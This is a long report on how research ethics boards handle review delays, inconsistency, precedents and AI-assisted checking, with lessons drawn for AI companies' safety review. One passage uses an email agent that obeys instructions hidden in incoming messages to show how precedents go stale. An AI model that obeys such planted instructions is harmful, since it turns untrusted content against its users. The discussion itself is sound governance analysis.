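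The longest delay the Institute for Progress found began before submission. A study of stored tissue samples took two and a half years to get approval, partly because the researchers had to go through an application writer employed by the university. The first draft alone took six months.

Someone who knows the process can save much of this time. A heart-attack study at 48 Veterans Affairs facilities cut the median time to get a facility's approval from 255 days to 94. *Recruitment activities for a nationwide, population-based, group-randomized trial* attributes this mainly to one experienced ethics-review specialist who joined the study's staff. An AI company might therefore save more time by lending a reviewer to a team filling in its first application than by hurrying the reviewer who will read it.

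### Why queues grow so fast near capacity

Suppose one reviewer can handle ten cases a week on average, and teams submit them at random times. If eight cases arrive in an average week, the reviewer has a day a week to spare, but cases still have to wait because several sometimes arrive together. The reviewer can't use a quiet Tuesday to deal with a case that won't arrive until Thursday. As arrivals approach ten a week, the reviewer has less spare time to clear a backlog, so each backlog lasts longer, and the next one often starts before the last is cleared.

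In the standard model of such a queue, the average number of weeks from submission to decision is

1 / (capacity − arrivals).

The model assumes that the time each case takes also varies at random and that the reviewer takes cases in order. With a capacity of ten a week, it gives these results:

| Arrivals a week | Average time | Average number of cases in hand | One case in 20 takes longer than |
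|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 weeks | 1 | 0.6 weeks |
| 8 | 0.5 weeks | 4 | 1.5 weeks |
| 9 | 1 week | 9 | 3 weeks |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks | 19 | 6 weeks |
| 9.9 | 10 weeks | 99 | 30 weeks |

A case takes about half a day's work in every row of the table. At 9.5 arrivals a week, it takes two weeks to finish, and the rest of that time is spent waiting. The reviewer is busy 95% of the time but looks lazy from the outside.

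Small changes also help a great deal when a reviewer is near capacity. If 9.5 cases arrive a week and the reviewer gets enough assistance to handle 11 a week instead of ten, the average review time falls from two weeks to about five days. If triage instead removes 1.5 cases a week, it falls to half a week. Submissions tend to bunch before launches, though, so actual waits are likely to be longer than these estimates.

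Review staff at the San Diego campus may have been working close to capacity. Between 2013 and 2016, new applications per staff member rose by only about 4%, from 69 to 72, but the median time staff took to process one rose from 13 days to 25. In a simple queue, the wait doubles when spare capacity halves, so a limit of about 75 applications per person would produce a similar rise. Other things may have changed in those three years, but Fontanesi and colleagues also blame staffing, and the campus has since hired more people. Withdrawn ethics applications also rose, from nine in 2013 to 43 in 2014, largely because companies' deadlines had passed.

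### Deciding while the team is in the room

At an ordinary meeting, a board that finds a small mistake approves the study on condition that the researchers correct it. They have up to a week to do so, and then the file goes back to the board's staff, so correcting one wrong number can take a week or two. The Medical College of Wisconsin set out to remove that step with what it calls "Real-Time IRB". The lead researcher and a colleague attend the meeting, and the study's sponsor joins by telephone to agree to any changes. If the application lists 30 participants and the consent form lists 40, the lead researcher or the colleague corrects the form on a computer and the board approves the study at the same meeting.

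Relias Media's *Real-Time IRB Process Reduces Turnaround by 71%* reports that the time from submission to approval fell from 70.6 days to 20. Pearce gives 63 and 18.8 days for the same scheme. The scheme itself probably saved less than the 50 days that the figures suggest, because the studies it accepted would probably have gone quickly anyway. Teams qualified only if they or a mentor had already submitted several applications without trouble. Under the Medical College of Wisconsin's *Eligibility and Expectations for Real-Time IRB Review* (2026), a study must also be a priority for its department. According to its *Real-Time IRB Review* page, the college aims to schedule a meeting within 14 to 20 days of receiving an application, provided the side reviews are complete. A board can fit only one such study into each meeting, because it needs an extra member of staff to look after the visitors.

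Having teams attend review meetings would suit an AI company, where the person who can change a model's permissions often works in the same building as the reviewers. It also helps with substantive problems, not only clerical ones. A pharmacist on the Milwaukee board noticed that one team planned to disguise its drug with a cover over the drip bag, although the drug came in a bottle. The board and the team worked out a solution during the meeting. Reviewers may find it harder to refuse a team that is in the room, so they should discuss anything more serious than a correction after the team has left.

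PRIM&R, a membership body for people in research oversight, has described an ethics office that let researchers book express appointments for low-risk studies. Turnaround times fell, and relations improved. But researchers decided for themselves whether their study was low-risk enough, and those who got it wrong hadn't left enough time for the longer review they needed. Briefly checking each application before confirming the appointment would avoid most of these surprises.

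### Running side reviews in parallel

A new AI product may need approval from security, privacy, legal and safety reviewers. If their reviews take 10, 15, 20 and 20 days, the total is 65 days when they run one after another and 20 days when they all start together. Caligiuri and colleagues list the choice between sequential and simultaneous reviews among the policies that could affect delay, but they didn't test it.

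Each additional review can add delay even when reviews run in parallel, because the team has to wait for the slowest. If each of four offices independently has an 80% chance of finishing within two weeks, the chance that all four will is only about 41%. A change that one office demands may also force another to restart its review. It is worth asking whether each review is needed, since the three California campuses with few side reviews suggest that many aren't.

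Extra committees can slow review even when they are meant to improve the applications that reach the board. *Scientific Review Committees as part of institutional review of human participant research* examined seven institutions that were introducing a new scientific review process, four of which previously had none. The boards' median review time rose from 24 days to 30. The boards approved about 40% of studies within 22 days both before and after the change, but the rest took longer than before.

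### One board for many hospitals

The largest reform addressed Silberman and Kahn's exception. Before it, a trial at 20 hospitals could need approval from 20 boards, which might make contradictory demands. The National Institutes of Health has required a single board for the multi-site studies it funds since January 2018, and the Common Rule has had a similar requirement since January 2020. The other hospitals sign an agreement to rely on the single board's decision.

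Central review looked promising in an early test, the INVESTED trial, which compared two flu vaccines in patients with heart disease. The Institute for Progress reports that hospitals relying on the central board got approval in an average of 81 days, compared with 121 days without such reliance. But the 121-day figure comes only from the central institution, because every other institution had handed over its review. The hospitals that relied on the central board also reported higher initial costs and more administrative work, and some still carried out parts of their own review.

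Duplicate local review can cancel out the time saved by using a single review board. *The efficiency of single institutional review board review* (2019) compared trials before and after the switch to a single board at the same six sites of a reproductive medicine network. The board's average review time fell from 66.7 days to 24, but the whole process took an average of 111 or 123 days, longer than before, because every institution still had to approve some parts locally, most often the wording of consent forms.

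National data suggest the same thing. *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)* (Serdoz, Edwards and colleagues, 2022) describes an online system that hospitals use to manage these arrangements. Sites got approval a median of 12 days after applying to the central board. In 2020, though, the median time between the lead site's approval and another site's application was 108 days. Local ethics offices took about 17 of those days, and the lead team took about 16 to prepare the application. Serdoz and colleagues think the local researchers probably spent most of the rest working out the new procedure. They have also heard of researchers who started a study once their own hospital had done its part, unaware that they still needed the central board's approval, so dividing up the review had removed a safeguard as well as adding a delay.

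With practice, a network with three central boards cut the median time from inviting a site to receiving its application from 147 days in 2018 to 95 in 2021, as Johnson, Singleton and colleagues (2022) report in *Key lessons and strategies for implementing single IRB review*. Even so, they call it a misconception that central review is or should be faster, and suggest that the single-IRB rule might apply only to studies with, for example, five or more sites. Pearce quotes a later assessment that the rule has often "shifted or even increased burden rather than reduced it", in reply to Tsan's argument that it had solved the problem of multiple reviews.

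Central approval was also slower in Europe. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* tracked a study of brain injuries in which local approval took a median of 50 days and central approval 138. Countries with central systems may differ in other ways. Approval took 98 days where one central approval covered the whole country, and 189 days where other hospitals then carried out extensive reviews of their own.

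StrokeNet, a US network for stroke trials, has a central board at the University of Cincinnati that approved its first study in 2014. In *Ten years of Central IRB review* (2026), Linke, Braggs-Brown and colleagues, several of whom help run the network, describe how the board gradually stopped doing work that didn't matter. The board had been approving every staff change at every hospital. In a sample of ten hospitals in one trial, 29 of the 48 changes it handled were staff changes. It now leaves most of these to the hospitals and reviews only changes involving lead researchers or people with conflicts of interest. It also stopped collecting signed consent forms to check that hospitals were using the right version, because the network's data centre was already doing so. Hospitals' own boards still sometimes repeated the whole ethics review, so the network sent a memo telling them not to.

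StrokeNet's central board has run for a decade, but Linke and colleagues don't show that it is faster than local review, and they concede that independent boards may approve protocols more quickly. An AI company with several product divisions could easily repeat the hospitals' mistake by creating a central safety review and leaving each division's old approval process in place. The company should decide which checks the central team will take over and tell the divisions to stop doing them.

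### Staffing and deadlines for an AI company

An AI company that wants short waits should plan for its reviewers to be busy about 80% of the time. The spare capacity is worth its cost. In the earlier example, raising capacity from ten cases a week to 11 saves each of 9.5 cases about 1.3 weeks, a total of nearly 13 project-weeks every week. If a project-week of delay costs only $5,000, the saving is about $63,000 a week, far more than a tenth of a reviewer's salary. Teams can do other work while they wait, which reduces the saving, but the extra capacity would be worthwhile even if the saving were much smaller. In quiet hours, reviewers can do work that they can drop when a case arrives, such as checking random entries in the log of exempt changes.

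Sharing a queue also shortens review times. If two reviewers have separate queues and each receive nine cases a week, a case takes one week on average. If they share a queue, it takes just over half a week, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. In 2019, StrokeNet's board similarly replaced a dedicated team with staff who could all handle its cases. The network struggled to hire quickly, so since 2020 it has also sent some studies to an independent board. An AI company could train a few engineers or outside specialists to help when submissions surge, but it should do so before a launch, since new reviewers will slow down the people who answer their questions.

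Fontanesi and colleagues used the records of earlier studies to build a model that predicts which applications will be slow, based on features such as whether the lead researcher was junior and the number of side reviews. In later applications, it identified 88% of the unusually slow staff reviews and 93% of the unusually slow committee reviews. The researchers propose handling such cases separately so that they don't delay the rest. At an AI company, the first model with a new capability might go straight to a senior reviewer with two clear weeks, while routine cases stay in the ordinary queue.

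A published deadline lets a team plan, but it should be longer than the average review time, because about 37% of cases in the queue model take longer than average. With nine arrivals a week, the average case takes one week, but reviewers would have to promise three weeks to meet the deadline 95% of the time. Boston University's board publishes both its median review time and the time within which it finishes three-quarters of its reviews. For full-board review, the second figure is 41 days, nearly twice the median.

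It also publishes how long each side had the file. Full-board reviews took a median of 22 days, and the researchers had the file for a median of only one day. *Ethics review of studies during public health emergencies* reports that the World Health Organization's full committee took an average of 18.8 working days to reach final approval of Ebola research, including 6.8 days waiting for a reply. Separate figures for each side make it harder to blame the wrong people for delays. The company should also publish the total, because otherwise reviewers could meet a deadline by sending the file back with a trivial question.

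In Boston University's survey for the first half of 2026, 91% of responses agreed that the review time had been acceptable and 9% disagreed. Twice as many, 18%, disagreed that the software was easy to use. A company that hears complaints about review should find out whether engineers dislike the wait or the form.

### Early advice and the hidden clock

Reviewers can prevent some delays by talking to a team before it submits. StrokeNet's chair works with lead researchers while they are still designing a trial, and raises questions such as how they will justify including vulnerable patients. There is demand for this kind of help. A liaison service at Columbia University gave 501 consultations in two and a half years (Abedin, Teller and colleagues, 2020, *A personalized Institutional Review Board Liaison Service*).

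Early advice can also make review look faster than it is. *Ethical Considerations Related to Return of Results from Genomic Medicine Projects* compares how long several institutions took to approve related genetic studies. Approval took between 11 and 90 business days, but the institution with the shortest approval had first spent several years in discussions that included the leaders of its review board. A company should therefore record when a team first asks for advice as well as when it submits. A reviewer who helped design a project may be reluctant to find fault with it later, so a different reviewer should make the final recommendation on risky work.

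### When a deadline passes

A deadline also needs a rule for what happens if reviewers miss it. The simplest is automatic approval, which gives reviewers a strong reason to be prompt and keeps engineers from waiting indefinitely. But the cases that miss a deadline are often the hardest ones, which most need review. A small increase in workload can also make many more cases late. In the queue model with a three-week deadline, 5% of cases are late at nine arrivals a week and 22% at 9.5. (The final share would be a little lower, because automatic approvals would shorten the queue by leaving cases unreviewed.) A team could also exploit the rule by submitting a huge file just before a holiday.

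Under a hold, nothing goes ahead until the reviewers decide. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm works this way. A hold makes sense when harm could come quickly and a pause does little damage. For ordinary projects, only the engineers suffer if the decision is late, so the reviewers have little reason to hurry. StrokeNet's agreements took longer to sign when there was less pressure. Its regional centres took a median of 30 days to sign their first agreements with the central board in 2014. When the network asked hospitals to renew well before the old agreements expired, they took over 100 days on average, partly because nothing bad would happen if they waited and partly because the network had outdated contact details.

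Escalation sends a late case to a more senior person. It works well if that person can give the reviewers more help, but an executive who only wants to launch will treat the missed deadline as a reason to approve the case. Frequent escalation is also less effective, because someone who has time to read two late cases a month will start to skim them if 40 arrive.

When a review misses its deadline, the right response depends on what could go wrong. Automatic approval is reasonable for light-review cases that the company can easily reverse, as long as reviewers check a sample afterwards. High-risk work should stay on hold while the case goes to an executive who is responsible for both the launch and the size of the review team. That executive should be able to add reviewers, set a new date with a stated reason, or allow a limited release if the evidence already supports one. They shouldn't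 be able to treat the delay as evidence that the project is safe.

### Why speed alone is a bad target

Reviewers can be fast simply by approving everything without reading it. The Johns Hopkins boards that were approving studies with little scrutiny before the 2001 suspension would probably have scored well on speed. Caligiuri and colleagues didn't try to measure the quality of review, so their figures don't show whether a fast committee was efficient or careless. Johnson and colleagues likewise warn against judging central boards by time alone.

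Reviewers can meet a time target while serving everyone worse. They can reject applications as incomplete to restart the clock, tell teams to wait before submitting, or choose easy cases first. Suppose a reviewer has nine cases that need an hour each and one that needs 40 hours. The median wait is 44.5 working hours if the reviewer starts with the large case, and 5.5 if they leave it until last. Doing the small cases first is sensible once, but if small cases keep arriving, the reviewer may never reach the large one, which is probably the most dangerous.

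Some waiting is useful, too. Fontanesi and colleagues point out that a study may need a pause because its design is too weak to produce an answer or because its balance of risk and benefit needs to improve. A company should therefore record why each long review took so long, and separate time spent in a queue from time spent waiting for evidence. If an important test takes three weeks to run, adding a reviewer won't make it faster, and cutting the test short to meet a deadline would defeat the purpose of the review.

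## Making like cases come out alike

Even a prompt review is hard to plan around if the answer depends on who reads the file. Studies run at many hospitals show how much reviewers can differ, because each hospital's ethics board judged the same protocol separately before the US began requiring a single board for such research. When Green and colleagues (2006) took one study to 43 Veterans Affairs clinics, the boards applied widely differing standards, and the study's staff spent about 4,680 hours on ethics review over 19 months.

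Laura Petersen, who ran a Veterans Affairs research centre in Houston, wanted to test whether bonuses would make doctors follow national guidelines on high blood pressure. According to Relias Media's *Quality improvement study hampered by IRB concerns*, she applied at 17 sites, and 14 eventually approved the study as minimal risk, one of them after only expedited review. Another board refused it because "the potential risk to hypertensive patients is too great". The study's subjects were the doctors and their institutions, not the patients, and the doctors would only have been following existing guidelines. Review took more than 27 months and nearly $170,000 of staff time.

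These differences can also distort the results. Petersen wanted findings that would apply to ordinary rural and community clinics, but the remaining sites were more often academic and specialty hospitals, whose patients are more complicated to treat. *Variations among institutional review board reviews* (Dziak, Anderson and colleagues, 2005) followed a telephone survey of patients at 15 primary care sites, four of which insisted on notifying patients first. Between 2% and 11% of patients refused where they had to opt out, compared with 37% at the one site where they had to opt in.

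*How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* found that approval of the same brain-injury study took one day at centres in Romania and Serbia and 535 days at a centre in Britain. National law can't explain all of that difference, because times also varied within countries, from 58 to 535 days in Britain and from 69 to 349 in Spain. But time is a poor measure of disagreement, because the researchers themselves accounted for about two-thirds of the time before the first approval in Norway and Denmark, and no board rejected the study.

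The European boards disagreed about how to classify the study. Boards in 14 of the 18 countries called it observational, meaning that researchers only watch what happens to patients. Boards in France and Hungary called it interventional, the Dutch called it observational with diagnostic interventions, and Serbia's board called it both observational and interventional.

### Why boards disagree

Some of these disagreements are about what a rule means. Boards probably classed the European study differently because they disagreed about whether the blood samples, follow-up tests and, at some sites, brain scans it added were part of ordinary care. Andrew Hedrick, who analyses protocols for the boards at Ohio State University, gives another example in Relias Media's *IRBs strive to improve consistency of study protocol decisions*. Some board members treat a survey as anonymous if it collects no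 names or addresses. Others notice that a ZIP code, combined with age, ethnicity and number of children, could identify many of the respondents. A written definition with a few worked examples would settle most such arguments.

A definition won't help reviewers who don't understand the work. Petersen blamed much of her trouble on boards with little experience of studies like hers, and suggested that they consult statisticians and health services researchers. The Institute for Progress argues that a university board may see a particular kind of complex trial once a year, while an independent board that reviews hundreds of them learns the common pitfalls and becomes more consistent. *IRBs inconsistently assess scientific merit* describes how boards learn about new technology from conferences and word of mouth, so each board at first has to handle it alone. One board had to work out what privacy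 protections researchers owed families when putting cameras on cribs to study sudden infant death. AI safety reviewers have to judge new technology on their own most of the time.

Fear also varies from one board to another. *Human subjects protection issues in QUERI implementation research* attributes variable and sometimes unnecessary standards to unclear guidelines and local worries about liability. A university whose clinical research the government had suspended in 1999 had reason to read the same guideline more strictly than a neighbouring university did. Within a company, a reviewer who once approved a model that later caused harm will probably be stricter than a colleague who has not had that experience.

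Finally, people can understand a proposal and still disagree about whether it is right. *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* reports that researchers sent one application to 12 British committees without telling them it was a comparison. The application proposed opt-out consent, so babies would take part unless their parents objected. Three committees rejected the application because they thought opt-out consent was unethical, but the majority accepted it. All 12 worked within the same national system, so clearer drafting probably wouldn't have made them agree.

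Laura Stark, a sociologist who has studied how boards deliberate, found that board members seldom reason from general rules, according to the National Academies' *Multisite and Multidisciplinary Studies*. They instead compare a protocol with cases they have decided before, and every board has decided different cases. Two boards can therefore contradict each other even when each follows its own past decisions faithfully. Training can't remove this cause of inconsistency, which adds to the differences in staffing, time and training that survey researchers have tended to blame.

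A manager should therefore find out why two reviewers disagreed before choosing a remedy. If they read a rule differently, someone should rewrite it. If one of them didn't know how an agent stores its memory, an engineer can explain it. But if they disagree about whether adults should be free to ask a model for dangerous medical advice, an executive has to decide, because more training won't settle the disagreement.

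### Does review have to be consistent?

Some philosophers think critics of ethics boards expect too much consistency. Edwards, Ashcroft and Kirchin argued in 2004 that committees can reach different decisions without any of them being at fault, since reasonable people weigh moral considerations differently. Friesen, Yusof and Sheehan (2019), in *Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?*, describe a "decision-maker's dilemma" for anyone who regularly makes complex moral decisions. Following a fixed procedure gives consistent answers but leaves out many things that matter morally, and using discretion to consider those things makes the answers inconsistent. Friesen, Yusof and Sheehan compare ethics review with criminal sentencing and choose discretion, with safeguards to improve consistency.

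The comparison with sentencing is a good one, but it only supports treating different cases differently. If the law fixed one sentence for every theft, a judge would have to treat someone who stole bread for a child like someone who stole a car for fun. Discretion lets the judge treat them differently, which isn't inconsistent because the cases differ. It is inconsistent when two judges give the same bread thief different sentences. That may be unavoidable when judges have discretion, but it isn't a reason to give it to them. *Managing What You Can't Measure* (Rosenfeld, 2020) makes a sensible distinction, accepting variation that reflects different facts or a new ethical argument but not variation that comes from an arbitrary process.

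Harvard Medical School's *Is IRB variability really a bad thing?* argues more hopefully that when boards differ, caring and reasonable people can discuss why, and may arrive at something like a public consensus. This works only if boards know they differ, so the article proposes that they routinely review one another's cases and open their decisions to public comment.

Engineers have a practical reason to object when reviewers decide like cases differently. Suppose one reviewer would let an agent send emails freely and another would require a person to approve each message. A team that doesn't know which reviewer it will get can't decide whether to build an approval screen. It can build one it may not need, wait, or try to submit when the lenient reviewer is on duty. Consistency is also one of Leventhal's six rules for a fair procedure.

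Variation between reviewers is harder to justify inside a company than between hospitals. Review boards in Spain and Sweden may rightly reflect different local values, but two reviewers in one company are protecting the same public, and the product will reach the same users whichever of them reviews it.

Companies should still want their reviewers to look for different things. A former security engineer and a former child-protection worker will notice different hazards in the same product, and they would miss some of these if both had to work through one list of questions. But they need to agree on how much risk is too much and what evidence is enough. Committees in Britain's National Health Service have moved in roughly this direction. Over more than 20 exercises in which several committees reviewed the same project, their decisions became more alike, while the reasons in their minutes continued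 to vary widely. More consistent decisions help applicants who only need approval, but not those who have to satisfy a different set of objections each time.

### Measuring agreement

To find out how consistent its reviewers are, a company can have two of them judge the same cases without seeing each other's decisions. Suppose they judge 100, with these results:

| | Reviewer B approves | Reviewer B blocks |
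|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A approves | 80 | 8 |
| Reviewer A blocks | 7 | 5 |

A and B agree on 85 cases out of 100, but they would agree on about 78 by chance alone. A approves 88% of the cases and B approves 87%. If each decided at random in those proportions, the chance that both would approve a case would be 0.88 × 0.87, and the chance that both would block it would be 0.12 × 0.13, for a total of 0.7812.

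Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

kappa = (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812) = 0.0688 / 0.2188 ≈ 0.31.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these two reviewers are less than a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. In the table, Reviewer A blocked 12 cases, and B would have approved seven of them. A team blocked by either reviewer had a better than even chance of approval from the other, which might lead engineers to distrust them both.

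Kappa falls when one answer is much more common than the other, even if reviewers agree just as often. If the two reviewers had both approved 43 cases and both blocked 42, with the same 15 disagreements, they would still have agreed 85% of the time, but kappa would be 0.70 instead of 0.31. A company therefore shouldn't use kappa to compare a team that blocks half its cases with one that blocks a tenth. Kappa is also imprecise in small samples. With 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval around 0.31 runs from about zero to 0.63. If both reviewers approve everything, chance agreement is 100% and kappa is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero. Raw agreement would be 100% even if neither reviewer had examined the cases, so a company should look at the whole table and not only at a score.

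Measuring agreement among reviewers who can also choose limited release requires a weighted version of kappa, which gives partial credit when decisions are close. For example, limited release versus blocking might count as half a disagreement, and full approval versus blocking as a whole one.

Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, propose a score for whether reviewers agree about their reasons, which none of the measures above captures. They base it on the British exercises, in which the Health Research Authority, which coordinates 67 committees in England, sends one project to several of them and compares the minutes. The score is the number of top themes in the minutes divided by the total number of themes. If the committees raised 40 themes and six counted as top themes, the score would be 0.15, and an applicant would have trouble guessing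 what the next committee would ask.

Committees in these exercises know they are being tested for consistency. As the neonatal study points out, they may examine the case more closely than usual, or barely discuss it because nothing depends on the result. The 12 committees in that study were not told about the comparison, which avoided this problem. An AI company could do the same by sending an ordinary submission to two reviewers and telling neither about the other.

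### Precedents, and how they preserve mistakes

Reviewers already rely on past cases, as Stark found, but mostly from memory, so their consistency depends on staff turnover. Boards whose members seldom change tend to develop inertia and notice a narrower range of problems, while boards with high turnover forget what they decided and contradict themselves. Written records are often little help. Rosenfeld points out that federal rules require a board's minutes to give reasons only for disputed decisions, and that many minutes contain the bare minimum, presumably for fear of liability.

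Seykora, Coleman and colleagues (2021), in *Steps toward a System of IRB Precedent*, tried to turn a board's old decisions into precedents that others could use. They wanted summaries that were comprehensive, valid, searchable and quick to produce, and they tested several methods on studies comparing the effectiveness of treatments. No method met all four requirements, their colleague Holly Fernandez Lynch told Relias Media, and the team concluded that boards would have to write the summaries during the review itself. That makes sense, since people who weren't at a meeting can't reliably reconstruct the board's reasons.

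If a company reviews 500 cases a year and each summary takes half an hour to write, the summaries will take up 250 hours. It could avoid most of that work by summarizing only the cases that settle a new question. Each summary should give the facts that mattered, the decision, the reason for it, and what would have changed it. Rosenfeld's design for review software would let members look up earlier studies by treatment, disease or level of risk. It would also flag reviews that took longer than expected, because those discussions are likely to be the informative ones.

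A board can begin with simpler measures. *Consistency is latest buzzword in IRB reviews* includes a form that asks applicants for the project number of any similar project the board has already reviewed. This takes very little work, but applicants have a strong incentive to mention approvals and leave out refusals. *Clarifying how to deploy the public interest criterion in consent waivers* recommends periodically summarising a batch of decided cases, so that a change of members has less effect on the outcome. England and Wales's Confidentiality Advisory Group has done this for research on medical records.

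Sharing precedents between institutions is harder. Sunnybrook Health Sciences Centre in Toronto has a bank of decisions that only its own staff can see, and the University of Otago in New Zealand has a public archive. According to Stark, researchers are often reluctant to donate current protocols because they fear losing their ideas, and protocols from finished projects go out of date sooner. AI companies would have the same worry about competitors, so they will probably keep their precedents to themselves.

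Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, an undated one-page summary, says that reviewers apply precedents, such as the company's approach to facial recognition, in a way "similar to a case law process", and that a new decision can become a precedent. It doesn't mention any way to overturn a precedent. Courts have appeals and higher courts for that purpose, and a company that borrows the idea of case law needs some equivalent.

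A binding precedent repeats any mistake the first reviewers made. Suppose a company will receive 20 similar cases, and reviewers have a 10% chance of deciding any one of them wrongly. If they judge each case afresh, they will make two mistakes on average. If the first decision binds the rest, the average is still two, but there is a 90% chance of no mistakes and a 10% chance of 20. Reviewers who judge afresh will also contradict one another, which makes mistakes easier to notice. Under a binding precedent, all 20 decisions agree even if they are all wrong.

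AI makes this worse because the facts behind a decision change quickly. Reviewers might block an email agent because the model obeys instructions hidden in incoming messages. A year later a new model resists nearly all such attacks, but the reviewers still cite the old case and wrongly block every email agent. Wrongly extending an approval is more dangerous. Reviewers might approve an agent that can search 50 employees' files, and another team might then cite that approval for a product with 50 million users without anyone asking whether it should apply.

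Like an individual approval, a precedent should therefore stop applying when the model, the users or the safeguards change substantially. It should also expire, perhaps after six months, unless someone renews it. Reviewers should be free to depart from it if they write down why, which is more or less Rosenfeld's test for justified variation. If a precedent blocks work, the company should occasionally let a reviewer who has not read it judge a new case. If that reviewer would approve the work, someone should reconsider the precedent.

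### Second readings and calibration meetings

Independent double review of a sample can expose individual inconsistency and bad precedents, but it takes reviewers' time. Suppose two reviewers can each handle ten cases a week and each receive nine. If they also reread a tenth of each other's cases, each has 9.9 a week, and in the queue model described earlier the average time to a decision rises from one week to ten. Second readings of low-risk work should therefore wait until the first decision has gone out and reviewers have spare time. High-risk work needs its second reading before approval, because finding a hazard after release may be too late. The company should hire enough reviewers to do these second readings.

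A company that double-reads 40 cases a year might find about six disagreements, which is far too few to calculate a reliable kappa but enough to discuss. At a calibration meeting, reviewers go through such cases and try to agree on how to decide similar ones in future. A policy committee at Ohio State does this for the university's boards. Hedrick told Relias Media that when staff notice widespread inconsistencies, they add them to the committee's agenda.

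Hedrick says that staff usually learn of inconsistent decisions when researchers complain that a board has demanded changes it didn't ask for in an earlier, similar study. Researchers have no reason to complain when a board is unusually lenient, so a committee that relied on complaints would hear mostly about decisions that were too strict, and would gradually make its boards more lenient. Hedrick also worries that one board may be approving research that is riskier than it should be. To find those cases, a company has to choose the sample of decisions itself and include plenty of approvals.

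Reviewers can also practise on invented cases. Two speakers at a 2014 conference planned to show an audience four short protocols, ask what people would want to know before approving them, and record the answers in a spreadsheet. This question is useful because reviewers who reach different decisions may have asked for different facts. Everyone should write an answer before the discussion starts. Otherwise the answers will show how well people agree with whoever speaks first, often the most senior person there. Eight reviewers meeting for two hours a month would spend a total of 192 hours a year on this.

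Some disagreements will remain after the meeting, as the one about opt-out consent might have. The executive responsible for review should then choose a rule, and the record should include both the rule and the losing side's argument. Reviewers can apply a rule they would have voted against, and engineers can plan around it. If the rule turns out badly, the next meeting can start from the written objection.

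### Language models that know a board's past decisions

A language model can search far more old cases than a reviewer has time to read. In *Chat-IRB?*, Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025) propose building one for each research ethics board. They would train an existing model on the literature and rules of research ethics, then on the board's own policies, minutes and decision letters, and let it retrieve those documents while it works. The model could check that applications were complete, suggest a level of review and draft a preliminary report. It could also compare a proposed decision with earlier ones and flag any conflict, which the board would then explain or resolve by reconsidering its decision. People would still make the final decisions.

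The proposal would probably make each board more consistent with itself, but not with other boards. Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect boards to judge some risks differently, such as the risk to a participant's reputation, and models trained on different boards' decisions would learn those differences. They also warn that a model could inherit a board's blind spots and that members might defer to it too readily. Zhao (2025), in *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research*, reports that critics have similar fears.

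One proposed safeguard is to test the model partly by comparing its recommendations with past human decisions on similar cases. This could hide the problem it is supposed to detect. If the board wrongly refused a whole class of studies for ten years, a model that refuses them too will score well. The company would need to include cases where it now knows the original decision was wrong.

So far, researchers have mainly tested simpler tasks:

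- Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, had GPT-4 and GPT-4o extract information from Japanese research documents. GPT-4o's output matched the expected answer 80% of the time for a study's aims and background and 100% for its design, and both models gave much the same answers over ten trials.
- *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* put 32 standard questions about information sheets for participants to three models, using six trial applications. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate and detected more departures from official guidance than the others.
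- *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse* used GPT-4.1 to work out from consent forms how researchers could reuse the data. Its accuracy averaged about 82%. If errors were independent, it would get ten such questions all right on only about 13% of forms.

All these models are now well behind the best ones, so the error rates are probably out of date. A bigger limitation is that reading a form correctly is different from judging it, and none of the three trials measured whether a model's help made reviewers' decisions on similar cases more consistent.

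Universities have begun with the least controversial use, helping applicants before they submit. App State, a university in North Carolina where more than 80% of applications need some editing, launched a proofreading tool in June 2025. It looks for major inconsistencies and unclear passages, and comments on whether a study might be exempt. The University of Alabama at Birmingham has been recruiting volunteers to try a similar tool, according to its *Volunteers Needed for User Testing*. If such a tool makes a mistake, a person on the board can still catch it. Both tools also give every applicant the same first check, which should remove some trivial differences between applications before a reviewer sees them.

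An AI company could build a decision-checking model more easily than a hospital could, but it would have to choose the underlying model carefully. One built on the company's latest model may share the next model's weaknesses and overlook the same dangers. The company would also have to pay someone to clean up the records of old decisions, restrict access to confidential ones and audit the results.

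The assistant can also create agreement that means very little. If two reviewers read the same draft recommendation before they decide, they will agree more often, and kappa will rise, even when the draft is wrong. Reviewers should record their own decisions before seeing the closest earlier cases and any conflict the assistant has found. The company can count how often reviewers then change their decisions, and have a third person who hasn't seen the assistant's advice check a sample of those changes.

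## Giving engineers findings they can use, reasons they can check and a way to appeal

Even reviewers who always agree with one another can send engineers findings that nobody acts on. The best evidence on how engineers treat warnings comes from static analysis tools, which look for bugs in code without running it. Google and Facebook built such tools for thousands of programmers and tracked which warnings led to a fix.

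### Which warnings engineers act on

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes how Google began with three failed attempts to make FindBugs part of programmers' daily work. FindBugs searches Java code for patterns that tend to cause bugs. In 2006, the company put the findings on a dashboard, which few people used. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings but fixed only 16%, because many of the bugs were real but too minor to bother with. Google then had the tool comment automatically on new code, but programmers stopped trusting it because of false alarms, and the company dropped it in 2011.

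Google's later tools follow stricter rules. A check that stops code from compiling must never raise a false alarm, and one that comments during code review, when a colleague reads a change before it goes in, must keep false alarms below 10%. Programmers can click "Not useful" on any comment, and if they do this too often, Google switches the check off until its author improves it. By January 2018, programmers were clicking "Not useful" about 250 times a day, while reviewers were clicking "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day.

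Google counts a warning as a false alarm if the programmer did nothing useful about it, even if the warning was correct. About once a week, someone complained that a check on a text-formatting function was wrong. Each time, the check was right and the programmer had used a formatting code that the function didn't accept. The team reworded the warning to say which code the function did accept, and the complaints stopped. AI safety reviewers who hear that a finding is wrong should check whether they explained it badly before they withdraw it.

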